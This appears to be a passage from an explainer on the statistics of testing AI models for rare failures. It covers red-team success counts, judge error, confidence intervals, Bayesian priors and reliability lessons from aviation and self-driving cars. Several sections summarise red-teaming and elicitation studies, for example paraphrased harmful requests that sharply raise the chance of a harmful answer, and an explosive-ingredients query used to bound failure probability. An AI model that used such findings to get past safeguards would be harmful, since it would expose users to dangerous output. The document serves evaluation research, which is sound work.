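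A successful attempt still shows that the failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red-teamers often want this kind of "existence proof". A single example of dangerous dosing advice refutes the claim that a model never gives it, however hard somebody searched for the example.

The success must be genuine. If a judge wrongly flagged 1.5% of safe outputs, 200 attacks on a model that never failed would produce three apparent successes on average. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two kinds of judge often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. They also examined ten prompts about politics that were listed as prohibited in a published benchmark, and found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Someone should therefore read the three transcripts and try to reproduce the results. Kaur calculates that a reproduced success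 multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the failure by 1/ε, where ε is the procedure's false positive probability. If ε is 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold.

The count also works out to about 67 attacks per success for this team, which helps in judging whether a similar attacker would give up before succeeding.

The failure rate in use could be lower or higher than the 1.5% found in testing. It could be practically zero if all three attacks relied on a string of nonsense characters that ordinary users never type. But if they relied on a phrase that worried patients often use, the rate among medical chats could be well above 1.5%. To estimate the rate in use from the test rate, a developer needs to know how often each kind of query occurs in use.

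A successful attack is stronger evidence that a model is unusually dangerous when the same attack rarely succeeds against acceptable models. Kaur compares a campaign that breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones with another that breaks 90% and 85%. A success in the first campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 9, while a success in the second multiplies them by only about 1.06.

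Observing a failure proves that it is possible, but can also be mild evidence for a lower failure rate. Kaur considers 520 independent prompts and two hypotheses, a failure rate of 1% and a rate of 0.5%. Exactly one failure in the 520 prompts favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven, because about five failures would be expected at the higher rate.

### What to believe when the conditions fail

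A developer with only those 200 attacks may still have to decide whether to release the model. Some philosophers would have the developer settle on one credence, using judgement where the statistics are insufficient. The best argument for this is that a single credence keeps decisions consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives Adam Elga's example of someone about to be offered two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. Anyone with a single credence in heads will find at least one bet worth taking. Someone whose credence spans the whole range from 0 to 1 has no clear reason to accept either, and may turn both down. Elga's critics replied that some decision rules for ranges forbid refusing both bets, and he acknowledged this in an erratum.

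The main objection to a single credence is that it implies more knowledge than the evidence supports. Spreading credence evenly over the possibilities doesn't avoid this, because the result depends on how the analyst describes them. Suppose two analysts know only that a failure rate lies between one in a million and one in a hundred. One spreads credence evenly over the rate, which puts about 90% on rates above one in a thousand. The other spreads it evenly over the number of uses per failure, which puts about 90% on rates below one in 100,000.

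Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce represent such a state of belief with a set of probabilities, each consistent with the evidence, instead of a single one. Joyce argues that a single number does not show how much evidence supports it. The coin known to be fair and the coin of unknown bias both get 50% for a single toss, but a range can be narrow for the first and wide for the second. Defenders of single credences reply that the difference already shows in how far each credence would move after another toss.

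When credences can be ranges, new evidence can make a precise credence vague, an awkward effect called *dilation*. Roger White's example uses a fair coin and a proposition about which the observer knows nothing, so their credence in it is the entire range from 0 to 100%. Someone who knows whether the proposition is true paints over the coin's markings, then writes the proposition on one side and its denial on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. The observer knows this and sees the coin land with the proposition showing. The coin has therefore landed heads if and only if the proposition is true, so the observer's credence in heads goes from 50% to the entire range from 0 to 100%. The same would have happened if the denial had shown.

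A judge of unknown accuracy produces the same effect. Suppose an output has a 50% probability of being a failure, and the judge is equally accurate on failures and safe outputs. The probability of failure becomes the judge's accuracy if the judge flags the output, or one minus that accuracy if the judge passes it. An observer who can't rule out any accuracy from 0 to 100% therefore starts with a probability of 50% but, after seeing either verdict, can't rule out any probability from 0 to 100%.

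Defenders answer that the verdict is relevant unless the accuracy is exactly 50%, but the observer can't tell whether it is evidence for or against a failure. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories, so the objection doesn't apply only to ranges. In practice, checking the judge against human labels removes most of the problem. If the judge's accuracy is between 80% and 95%, a flag moves the probability of a failure from 50% to between 80% and 95%.

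If the committee starts with every possible credence in a hypothesis, from 0 to 1, ordinary evidence never narrows the range. Walley proposes starting with a range that excludes the extremes, but the analyst must then choose its endpoints, which takes the same kind of judgement as choosing a single credence.

The remaining position is to give no numerical probability. Reichenbach gave similar advice for conflicting reference classes, and John Norton argues that no probability assignment reasonably fits certain cases. The best argument for declining is that people will treat any number as information in later calculations. Someone will multiply a guessed failure rate by a billion uses, and readers will mistake the result for a finding. A developer without a number can still act on the three successes, for example by fixing the weakness, restricting access or monitoring medical chats more closely.

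The main objection is that declining to give a probability ignores evidence that does constrain belief, such as the rates for medical chats and for persistent attackers. Without a probability, the developer also can't say how much delay or lost usefulness a reduction in the risk would be worth. Releasing the model still implies that the risk is small enough to accept, but others have no figure to challenge.

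## What does a test with no failures, or only a few, show?

The 200 red-team attacks could not support an ordinary margin of error, because the attackers chose their prompts and learned as they went. Suppose instead that testers draw N queries independently from the deployment distribution, take one response to each and judge every response correctly. If the failure rate is p, the number of failures follows the binomial distribution:

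P(exactly k failures) = C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N−k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N trials fail. For a clean test, one with no failures, the formula reduces to (1 − p)^N.

### The rule of three

A clean test is possible at any failure rate below 100%, but high rates make it unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have a probability of only 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives it for small medical trials by setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05, which gives

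upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule has appeared in the medical literature since 1975, and drug regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial.

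Kaur applies the rule to tests of AI models. If a model has no failures on AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, and a model with no failures on it has an upper bound of one in 701.

A million trials without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of three in a million. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 3,000 failures. The test can't rule out that many, but the true number could be zero. To get the bound below one in a billion (10⁻⁹), testers would need about three billion trials without a failure, which is more than the number of messages ChatGPT users sent per day in mid-2025.

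More generally, after N clean trials the upper bound on the expected number of failures in M uses is 3M/N. This bound is below one only if the test is more than three times as large as the deployment. For the upper bound on the probability of at least one failure to be below 5%, the test has to be about 58 times as large as the deployment.

A model with a serious flaw can easily pass a test. Kaur calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% probability of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 95% probability. Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a developer retrains a model five times without changing its failure rate of one in 1,000, and tests each version on 1,000 fresh queries. Each version has a 37% probability of passing, but there is a 90% probability that at least one passes. The rule of three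 therefore doesn't apply to a result with no failures if it was picked from several tests.

### The interval after a few failures

Clopper and Pearson published the standard method for a test with some failures in 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give its equations. For k failures in N trials, the two ends of the 95% interval satisfy

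P(k or more failures, if the rate is the lower end) = 2.5%

P(k or fewer failures, if the rate is the upper end) = 2.5%

A computer finds both ends of the two-sided 95% interval using the binomial formula. With no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end is about 3.7/N. This is higher than the one-sided bound of about 3/N because the two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side instead of 5%.

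| Failures in a million trials | Simple estimate for a billion uses | 95% interval for a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3,700 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 25 to 5,600 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 620 to 8,800 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 4,800 to 18,400 |

The first failure raises the upper end of the interval by only about half, but it moves the lower end above zero. With one failure, the upper end is more than 200 times the lower end, and with ten failures it is about four times the lower end. If the red team's 3 successes in 200 attacks had come from independent random draws, the interval for the success rate would run from 0.3% to 4.3%.

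### Why 95% confidence is not 95% credence

The 95% in a 95% upper bound describes the method used to calculate it. If testers used that method on many models, at least 95% of the bounds would be above the true failure rates. The 95% isn't the probability that one particular bound is correct once the testers have seen the data, so a bound of one in 1,000 doesn't by itself justify 95% credence that the failure rate is lower than that. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this misreading the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy. It is common even among people with long experience and a good education, according to a systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*.

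The two figures can differ greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company builds 1,000 models, of which 990 fail on average once in 900 outputs and 10 never fail. Testers take 3,000 outputs from each model. About 35 of the 990 show no failures by luck, and the 10 that never fail also show none. All 45 get an upper bound of about one in 1,000, which is wrong for 35 of them. Someone who knew this split should therefore have only 22% credence that a model with a clean test has a failure rate below its bound. The method's guarantee still holds, because the other 955 models get higher bounds that are correct, so only 35 of the 1,000 bounds are wrong.

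If 990 of the models never failed and 10 failed once in 900 outputs, the right credence after the same clean test would be above 99.9%. The test alone can't settle which credence is right. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that calculating an interval with a 95% probability of containing the true value requires a prior distribution as well as the test data.

Even without a prior, a test with no failures can be used to compare specific failure rates. From Kaur's figures, 520 prompts with no failures favour a rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but favour 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. A benchmark of this size therefore provides good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

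### Repeated prompts and the effective sample size

Testers often sample the same prompt many times, or write dozens of prompts from one template. Results for the same prompt tend to agree, so they carry less information about new prompts than results from unrelated prompts would. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of outputs, m is the number per prompt, and ρ is the intraclass correlation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines ρ as the share of total variance that lies between groups, which here are prompts. The effective sample size is n if ρ is 0 and falls to the number of prompts if ρ is 1, because each prompt then gives the same result every time. However many times testers repeat each prompt, the effective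 sample size can't exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, collected 2,400 responses, an average of 20 per prompt. With a measured ρ of 0.258, these were equivalent to 407 independent responses. By the same formula, collecting more responses per prompt could not have raised that number above about 465. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar loss in a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to losing nearly nine-tenths of the questions.

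When failures are rare, testing related prompts can make a result with no failures much weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose one family of prompts in a hundred always makes a model fail and the others never do, so the average failure rate is 1%. If testers use 20 paraphrases from each of 50 families, they have a 61% probability of seeing no failures in 1,000 prompts, whereas 1,000 unrelated prompts would almost certainly include a failure. If they saw none and treated the prompts as independent, they would report an upper bound of 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a model in which the failure rate varies between groups of prompts.

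A failure rate also depends on whether the report counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude 2. The model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, so the interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, and the report doesn't include the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive one.

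Repeated outputs count in full when the question is about the same prompts. Angell and colleagues wanted to know how 313 specific harmful requests behaved, so the 10,000 outputs they sampled for each were not redundant. Repeated sampling raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 99.5% for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. If a request is sampled once at random and the answer is harmless, the upper bound on its probability of eliciting a harmful answer is 95%, which is almost useless. For the 80 or so requests that Llama-3.1-8B never answered harmfully in 10,000 attempts, the bound is about three in 10,000.

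The 3.13 million outputs are much weaker evidence about other harmful requests. If ρ were 0.1, they would count as about 3,100. Small changes in wording can also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests without trying to bypass the safeguards, then estimated the elicitation probabilities by importance sampling, a method for failures too rare to count directly. Paraphrasing one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. Getting ten thousand harmless answers to the original wording would not have revealed this risk.

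### When the judge makes mistakes

When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the trial studied, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. In a test of an AI model, thoroughness depends largely on the judge.

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of safe outputs that it passes. One minus the specificity is the false positive rate. Together they determine how many outputs the judge will flag:

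flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

If the true failure rate is one in 100,000, the sensitivity is 90% and the false positive rate is 0.1%, then 100,000 outputs will contain one real failure on average. That failure contributes an average of 0.9 flags, and the 99,999 safe outputs contribute about 100. The testers therefore get about 101 flags, of which about one is real. If they counted every flag as a failure, they would overestimate the failure rate about a hundredfold.

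Rearranging the formula gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt to language models:

p = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

On average, the correction recovers the true rate. In any one test, though, the number of flags can be about ten higher or lower by chance, which is far more than the 0.9 flags expected from real failures. The corrected rate is twelve in 100,000 if the test produces 111 flags, and below zero if it produces 91.

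The false positive rate is itself an estimate, and its precision depends on how many outputs people have labelled by hand. Lee and colleagues show that a larger test doesn't reduce the resulting uncertainty. If testers find 10 false flags among 10,000 safe outputs, they will estimate the false positive rate at 0.1%, with a standard error about thirty times the failure rate they are trying to measure. Reducing the standard error to the size of that failure rate would take about ten million hand-labelled outputs.

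*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds these uncertainties into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a set limit. The test converts the limit on failures into a limit on flags, then tightens it to allow for errors in the judge's estimated accuracy. One of the paper's main comparisons uses a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. Even at this high limit, every practical method does worse than an ideal one that knows the judge's error rates exactly. With a limit of one in 100,000 and the judge described above, testers would have to distinguish a flag rate of 0.1009% from 0.1000%.

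For rare failures, it is usually better for people to read every flagged output. Reading 101 transcripts is manageable and removes the false positives, but it doesn't find the failures that the judge missed. If the judge catches a share s of failures and the readers confirm none of its flags, the upper bound rises from 3/N to 3/(sN), which is a small increase at 90% sensitivity but a doubling at 50%. To estimate s, testers need real failures, which they may have to produce on purpose, perhaps from a model without safeguards. Such failures may be easier to spot than the ones that matter.

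Asking the same judge to rate an output again helps very little, because a judge that misreads it once tends to misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from each of several judge models on one benchmark, and found that a judge's ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

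### How much judges differ

A judge's error rates also depend on which model's outputs it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading one model's answers and 0.09 when grading another's. Error rates measured on one model may therefore be wrong for its successor. In Fiedler's simulations, a correction based on the wrong model's error rates could be worse than no correction.

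Olmo-3-7B's figure is much lower than Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. This suggests that false positives don't explain the 74%, but only if the judge is equally accurate on both models' outputs.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives stronger grounds for caution, because it checked the StrongREJECT judge, which Angell and colleagues also used. People labelled 6,642 outputs that this judge had flagged as harmful, from four models including Llama-3.1-8B. By the paper's counts, they rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. Many of the outputs came from attacks that garble the prompt or try thousands of variations, so the share of false flags may be lower for the plain requests that Angell and colleagues used. Still, if a single flag is enough to count a query as failing, false positives will accumulate as more outputs are sampled. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs per query before concluding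 that the model has failed.

It also reports that four other judges did little better than chance on these outputs. This result overstates how bad they are in ordinary use, because the sample contained only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out the many obvious refusals that any judge would get right.

Some disagreements come from different definitions of failure rather than mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla. A judge that looks for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack, while a person might say it couldn't plausibly harm anyone. Of the 76 red-teaming papers the paper reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

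They then ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. One judge rated Llama 2 as more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, another found the reverse, and a human annotator found little difference. Even with a single judge that scores outputs from 1 to 5, moving the cutoff from 3 to 5 reduced the success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. The human labels came from one person, so they aren't a perfect standard either. A Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't account for any of this variation, because its calculation treats the failure count as correct.

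### Lower bounds from the tree of outputs

Anyone who can read a model's probabilities for each next word can calculate a lower bound on a query's elicitation probability without sampling error. Nazeri and colleagues treat all the possible responses to a prompt as a tree. Each branch adds one *token* (a word or part of a word), to which the model assigns a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability that the model will produce that text.

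Suppose a response has a 0.1% probability of starting with "Sure", a 20% probability of then continuing with a particular second token, and a 50% probability after that of continuing with a third token that makes the text a failure. That branch has a probability of 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5, or one in 10,000. The method assumes that once a text is a failure, it stays one whatever follows, so the search can stop there and add the branch's full probability to a running total. No response can follow two separate branches, so the total cannot exceed the true elicitation probability.

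The tree is far too large to search completely, so the algorithm starts with branches that are fairly probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful responses. If this guide is poor, the search finds fewer failures and the bound is lower but still valid.

In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with each token restricted to the model's ten most likely. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no failures and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of failure. With the same budget, their tree search proved that this probability was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 2.4 million. For a similar request to Phi-4, the lower bound was only 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

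The proof covers whatever the judge counts as a failure. Here the judge checked for three chemical names, so a response that mentioned one of them in a warning would count as a failure. The assumption that a failure remains a failure as more text is added holds for a keyword list, but it might not hold for a judge whose verdict can change when a later sentence contradicts an earlier one.

A lower bound on the failure rate can be enough to reject a model. If a developer has promised that this query will fail less than once in a billion attempts, a lower bound of one in 2.4 million proves the promise false, whatever the rest of the tree contains. If people sent the query ten million times, the expected number of failures would be at least four.

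A lower bound on the failure probability can't show that a model is safe, because the unexplored branches might contain many more failures. Phi-4's tiny bound doesn't show that Phi-4 is safer than Llama, and a bound of zero means only that the search found no failures. Showing that a model is safe requires an upper bound. The search could produce one by adding up the probabilities of the branches it had found to be safe and subtracting the total from 1, but each safe response is very improbable. Even if the model gave every token a probability of 80%, a particular 128-token response would have a probability of about four in ten trillion, so the search would have to check trillions of such responses to account for most of the probability.

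## How much does the answer depend on what was believed before the test?

A test with no failures in N trials gives an upper bound of about 3/N on the failure rate. To get a credence, an analyst also needs a prior distribution, meaning their credences over the possible failure rates before the test. The prior hardly matters if the test produces many failures, but it can matter more than the test if there were no failures and the deployment will be much larger than the test.

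The calculations below keep the earlier assumptions that testers draw queries independently from the deployment distribution and judge every response correctly.

### Updating a failure rate

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior credence in each failure rate by the probability of the test result at that rate, then rescales so that the credences add up to 1. For k failures in N trials, the probability of the result is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(N−k). The algebra is easiest when the prior has the same form. Such a prior is a *Beta distribution*, with a density proportional to

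p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

The analyst chooses a and b. Multiplying the two expressions gives another Beta distribution, the posterior, with a + k in place of a and b + N − k in place of b. The prior therefore works like an earlier, imaginary test with a failures and b successes. The probability that the next use fails is the posterior's average:

P(next use fails) = (a + k) / (a + b + N)

A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally credible, has a = b = 1. The formula becomes (k + 1)/(N + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. After 10,000 trials with no failures, the estimated probability that the next use fails is 1 in 10,002.

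The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with a = b = ½. It gives the same results whether the analyst works with failures per use or uses per failure, whereas spreading credence evenly over one gives different results from spreading it evenly over the other. Jeffreys's prior puts more credence on very low rates than the uniform prior does, and after 10,000 clean trials it gives the next use a one in 20,002 probability of failing.

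The two priors give failure rate estimates that differ by a factor of two after a test with no failures. The estimates would differ by only about 5% after ten failures in 10,000 trials.

### From the next use to the next 100 million

A small disagreement about one use can become a very large one over a whole deployment. Under a uniform prior, the first use after N clean ones passes with probability (N + 1)/(N + 2). If it does pass, the analyst has N + 1 clean results, so the second passes with probability (N + 2)/(N + 3), and so on. When the n fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels:

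P(no failure in the next n uses) = (N + 1) / (N + n + 1)

For a Jeffreys prior and a large N, the answer is close to the square root of this.

Suppose a model passes all 10,000 tests and is then used 100 million times in deployment. The probability of no failure in deployment is about 0.0001 under the uniform prior and about 0.01 under the Jeffreys prior.

A third analyst starts out 50% confident that the failure is impossible and spreads the other 50% evenly over all failure rates. A clean test is certain if the failure is impossible, but otherwise has a probability of only one in 10,001. The clean result therefore raises the analyst's probability that the failure is impossible from 50% to 99.99%, and the probability of no failure in deployment is also about 99.99%.

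| Prior | No failure in next 10,000 uses | In next million | In next 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Jeffreys | 71% | 10% | 1% |
| Half on "impossible", half uniform | 99.995% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

All three analysts saw the same test and applied Bayes' rule correctly.

### Why the test can't settle the disagreement

A test of 10,000 queries can rule out high failure rates, but it hardly distinguishes between the low rates that matter for a deployment of 100 million uses.

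| True failure rate | Probability of a clean test | Probability of no failure in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| One in 100 million | 99.99% | 37% |
| One in 10 million | 99.9% | 0.005% |
| One in a million | 99% | Practically 0 |
| One in 10,000 | 37% | Practically 0 |

A clean result is almost equally likely at each of the first four rates, so it barely changes how probable they are relative to one another. An analyst who thought a rate of zero and a rate of one in 10 million were equally likely before the test should still think so afterwards.

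A clean result had a 50% probability under the third analyst's prior and only a 0.01% probability under the uniform prior, so the test favours the third analyst by a factor of about 5,000. But the uniform prior did badly because it put 99% of its probability on failure rates above 1%, which few developers would believe about a model they were ready to release. The result is not evidence that failure is impossible. If a fourth analyst replaced "impossible" with "one in 10 million", the clean test would have been almost exactly as probable, and the probability of no failure in deployment would be 0.005%.

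### Aircraft, reactors and cars

Engineers met this problem decades ago in civil aviation, where the best-known reliability target is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that testing cannot show that software meets this target. They consider the target itself reasonable, because for one critical system on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft it implies about a 10% probability of at least one such failure in 30 years.

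Under the continuous-time version of the uniform-prior formula, a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. It therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it would first need to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

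A stronger prior reduces the amount of testing needed, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior. In one example, an engineer wants to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. Under one prior that gives this result, the probability was already 46% before the test.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long engineers would have to test a system to see one failure. If the system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. But for a slow system that receives one input a month, the wait is only 16 days if engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second.

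Language models partly fit this exception, because developers can run many copies at once without waiting for user queries. But someone still has to judge every response, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. Deployments are also very large, and under a uniform prior the answer depends on the test's size relative to the deployment, however quickly the test runs.

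*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car's fatality rate is no higher, testers would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths occurred at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

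Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that it does not need such reliable software. For instance, under guidelines for British nuclear plants, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection.

### Taking the worst case

Most experts could not defend an exact prior over every possible failure rate, but they may be able to defend one or two statements about the prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference* considers every prior consistent with those statements and reports the worst result.

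Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, began with a single statement and no test data. Suppose an engineer has 99% credence that a failure rate is below one in 100,000. In the worst case, the rate is exactly one in 100,000 with 99% probability, and with the remaining 1% probability the system always fails. If x is the engineer's doubt and y is the claimed rate, the probability that the next use fails is at most

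x + y − xy

Bishop and colleagues were examining an informal argument that 99% confidence in a failure probability of at most one in 100,000 makes it safe to treat one in 1,000 as certain. With x = 0.01 and y = 0.00001, their formula gives a worst case of about 1%, almost all of it from the doubt. That is ten times higher than one in 1,000.

Clean test results improve the worst case considerably, because they rule out a system that always fails. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved a theorem for an analyst whose only stated belief is a credence P₀ that failure is impossible. After N clean uses, the probability of no failure in the next n is at least the smallest value, over all rates q, of

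[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^(N+n)] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)^N]

The worst prior puts all the remaining credence on a single rate q. The worst value of q is intermediate, because the clean test would have nearly ruled out a high rate, and with a very low rate the deployment would probably be clean too. When the deployment is the same size as the test, a P₀ of 50% guarantees at least an 83% probability of no failure, and a P₀ of 90% guarantees at least 97%. As the deployment grows, the guarantee falls towards P₀.

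After 10,000 clean tests, a P₀ of 50% guarantees only a 50.03% chance of no failures in 100 million uses. In the worst case, the other half of the credence is all on a q of about one in 10 million. The third analyst's 99.99% therefore depended on how they spread that half. They spread it evenly, which looked pessimistic because most of it went on very high failure rates, but a clean test easily rules those out. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a prior that is pessimistic before a test can be optimistic after it.

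Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the approach to the question that Kalra and Paddock had asked. Suppose a company has credence θ that its car's fatality rate is at or below an ambitious goal g, and wants to show that the rate is below a less demanding limit u. After N clean miles, their theorem guarantees a credence of at least

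θ(1 − g)^N / [θ(1 − g)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − u)^N]

Let u be the human fatality rate and g the company's goal, a rate a hundred times lower. If the company starts with 90% credence that it has met the goal, its odds are 9 to 1, and it needs 19 to 1 to reach 95% credence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. A run of 69 million clean miles is enough, because such a run is about half as likely at u as at g. With only 10% initial credence, the company would need 476 million miles, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. No number of clean miles would justify confidence in a rate below g, since the company stated no belief about such rates.

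The exact shape of a prior can affect the result even when analysts agree on its main features. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many failure-free uses would justify 99% credence in no failure over the next 46. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between that and one in 10,000, and higher. Under the worst prior consistent with those probabilities, the answer is 46,861. The shorter test's apparent strength came mostly from the exact shape of the prior, which an analyst might have chosen only for convenience.

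The worst-case result is only as reliable as the beliefs and assumptions behind it. An analyst who overstates P₀ will get an overstated guarantee. Salako and Muhammad also cite earlier work in which small departures from independence between uses had a large effect on the results.

### Where a prior for an AI model could come from

Experts' unaided judgement is a weak source of prior beliefs. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many forecasts and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Someone who assesses critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

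A developer could instead use its record with earlier models. If five models caused no harm of a certain kind, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 6/7, or about 86%, that the sixth won't either. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same formula to software products built by one method, and find that a short run of successes supports only modest claims. They add that the new product may not belong in the same group as the old ones, and that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. An AI model with a new capability, such as control of a web browser, may fail in ways that no earlier model could. Developers would need to measure how well one model's failure rate has predicted the next one's.

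Related failures in the same model can also inform a prior. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) groups tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and subdomains, such as Python and C++. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for other subdomains in the same domain, but not those in other domains. The method weights each kind of task by how often users need it, then calculates the probability of no failure over a given number of future tasks. It uses a set of priors instead of one, so the output is a range that shows how much the prior matters. The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it does not cover long conversations or agents that carry information from one step to the next.

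The choice of prior matters much less when failures are frequent. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates how often a model behaves acceptably from repeated responses to each prompt. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it finds a 90% probability that, for at least one prompt, the tested model responds safely less than 2% of the time. A few responses per prompt were enough to cover the whole benchmark without making the estimate more sensitive to the prior.

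Knowing how developers built a system may justify some credence that a failure is practically impossible. Zhao and colleagues base their 90% prior on separate safety systems that are simple enough for engineers to verify, such as one that stops the car. The equivalent for an AI agent might be a spending limit that ordinary code enforces outside the model. The same credence would be harder to defend for the model alone, because a language model normally gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so a harmful response is rarely strictly impossible.

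Strigini and Povyakalo also allow for "quasi-fault-freeness", a failure rate above zero but too low to matter in practice. At one failure per trillion uses, a deployment of 100 million uses would have a 0.01% probability of any failure. It is difficult to find evidence that the rate is one in a trillion rather than one in 10 million, because the clean test is consistent with both.

### Patches and new versions

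When testers find a failure, developers usually fix it and test again. Ignoring the earlier results and starting a new count can be too lenient, though it may seem cautious. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Littlewood and Wright to count both the failure and the earlier successes, and to assume that the fix changed nothing. Under a uniform prior, one failure raises the required total from 4,602 uses to 9,229. A tester who restarted the count after a failure on the hundredth use would stop at 4,702.

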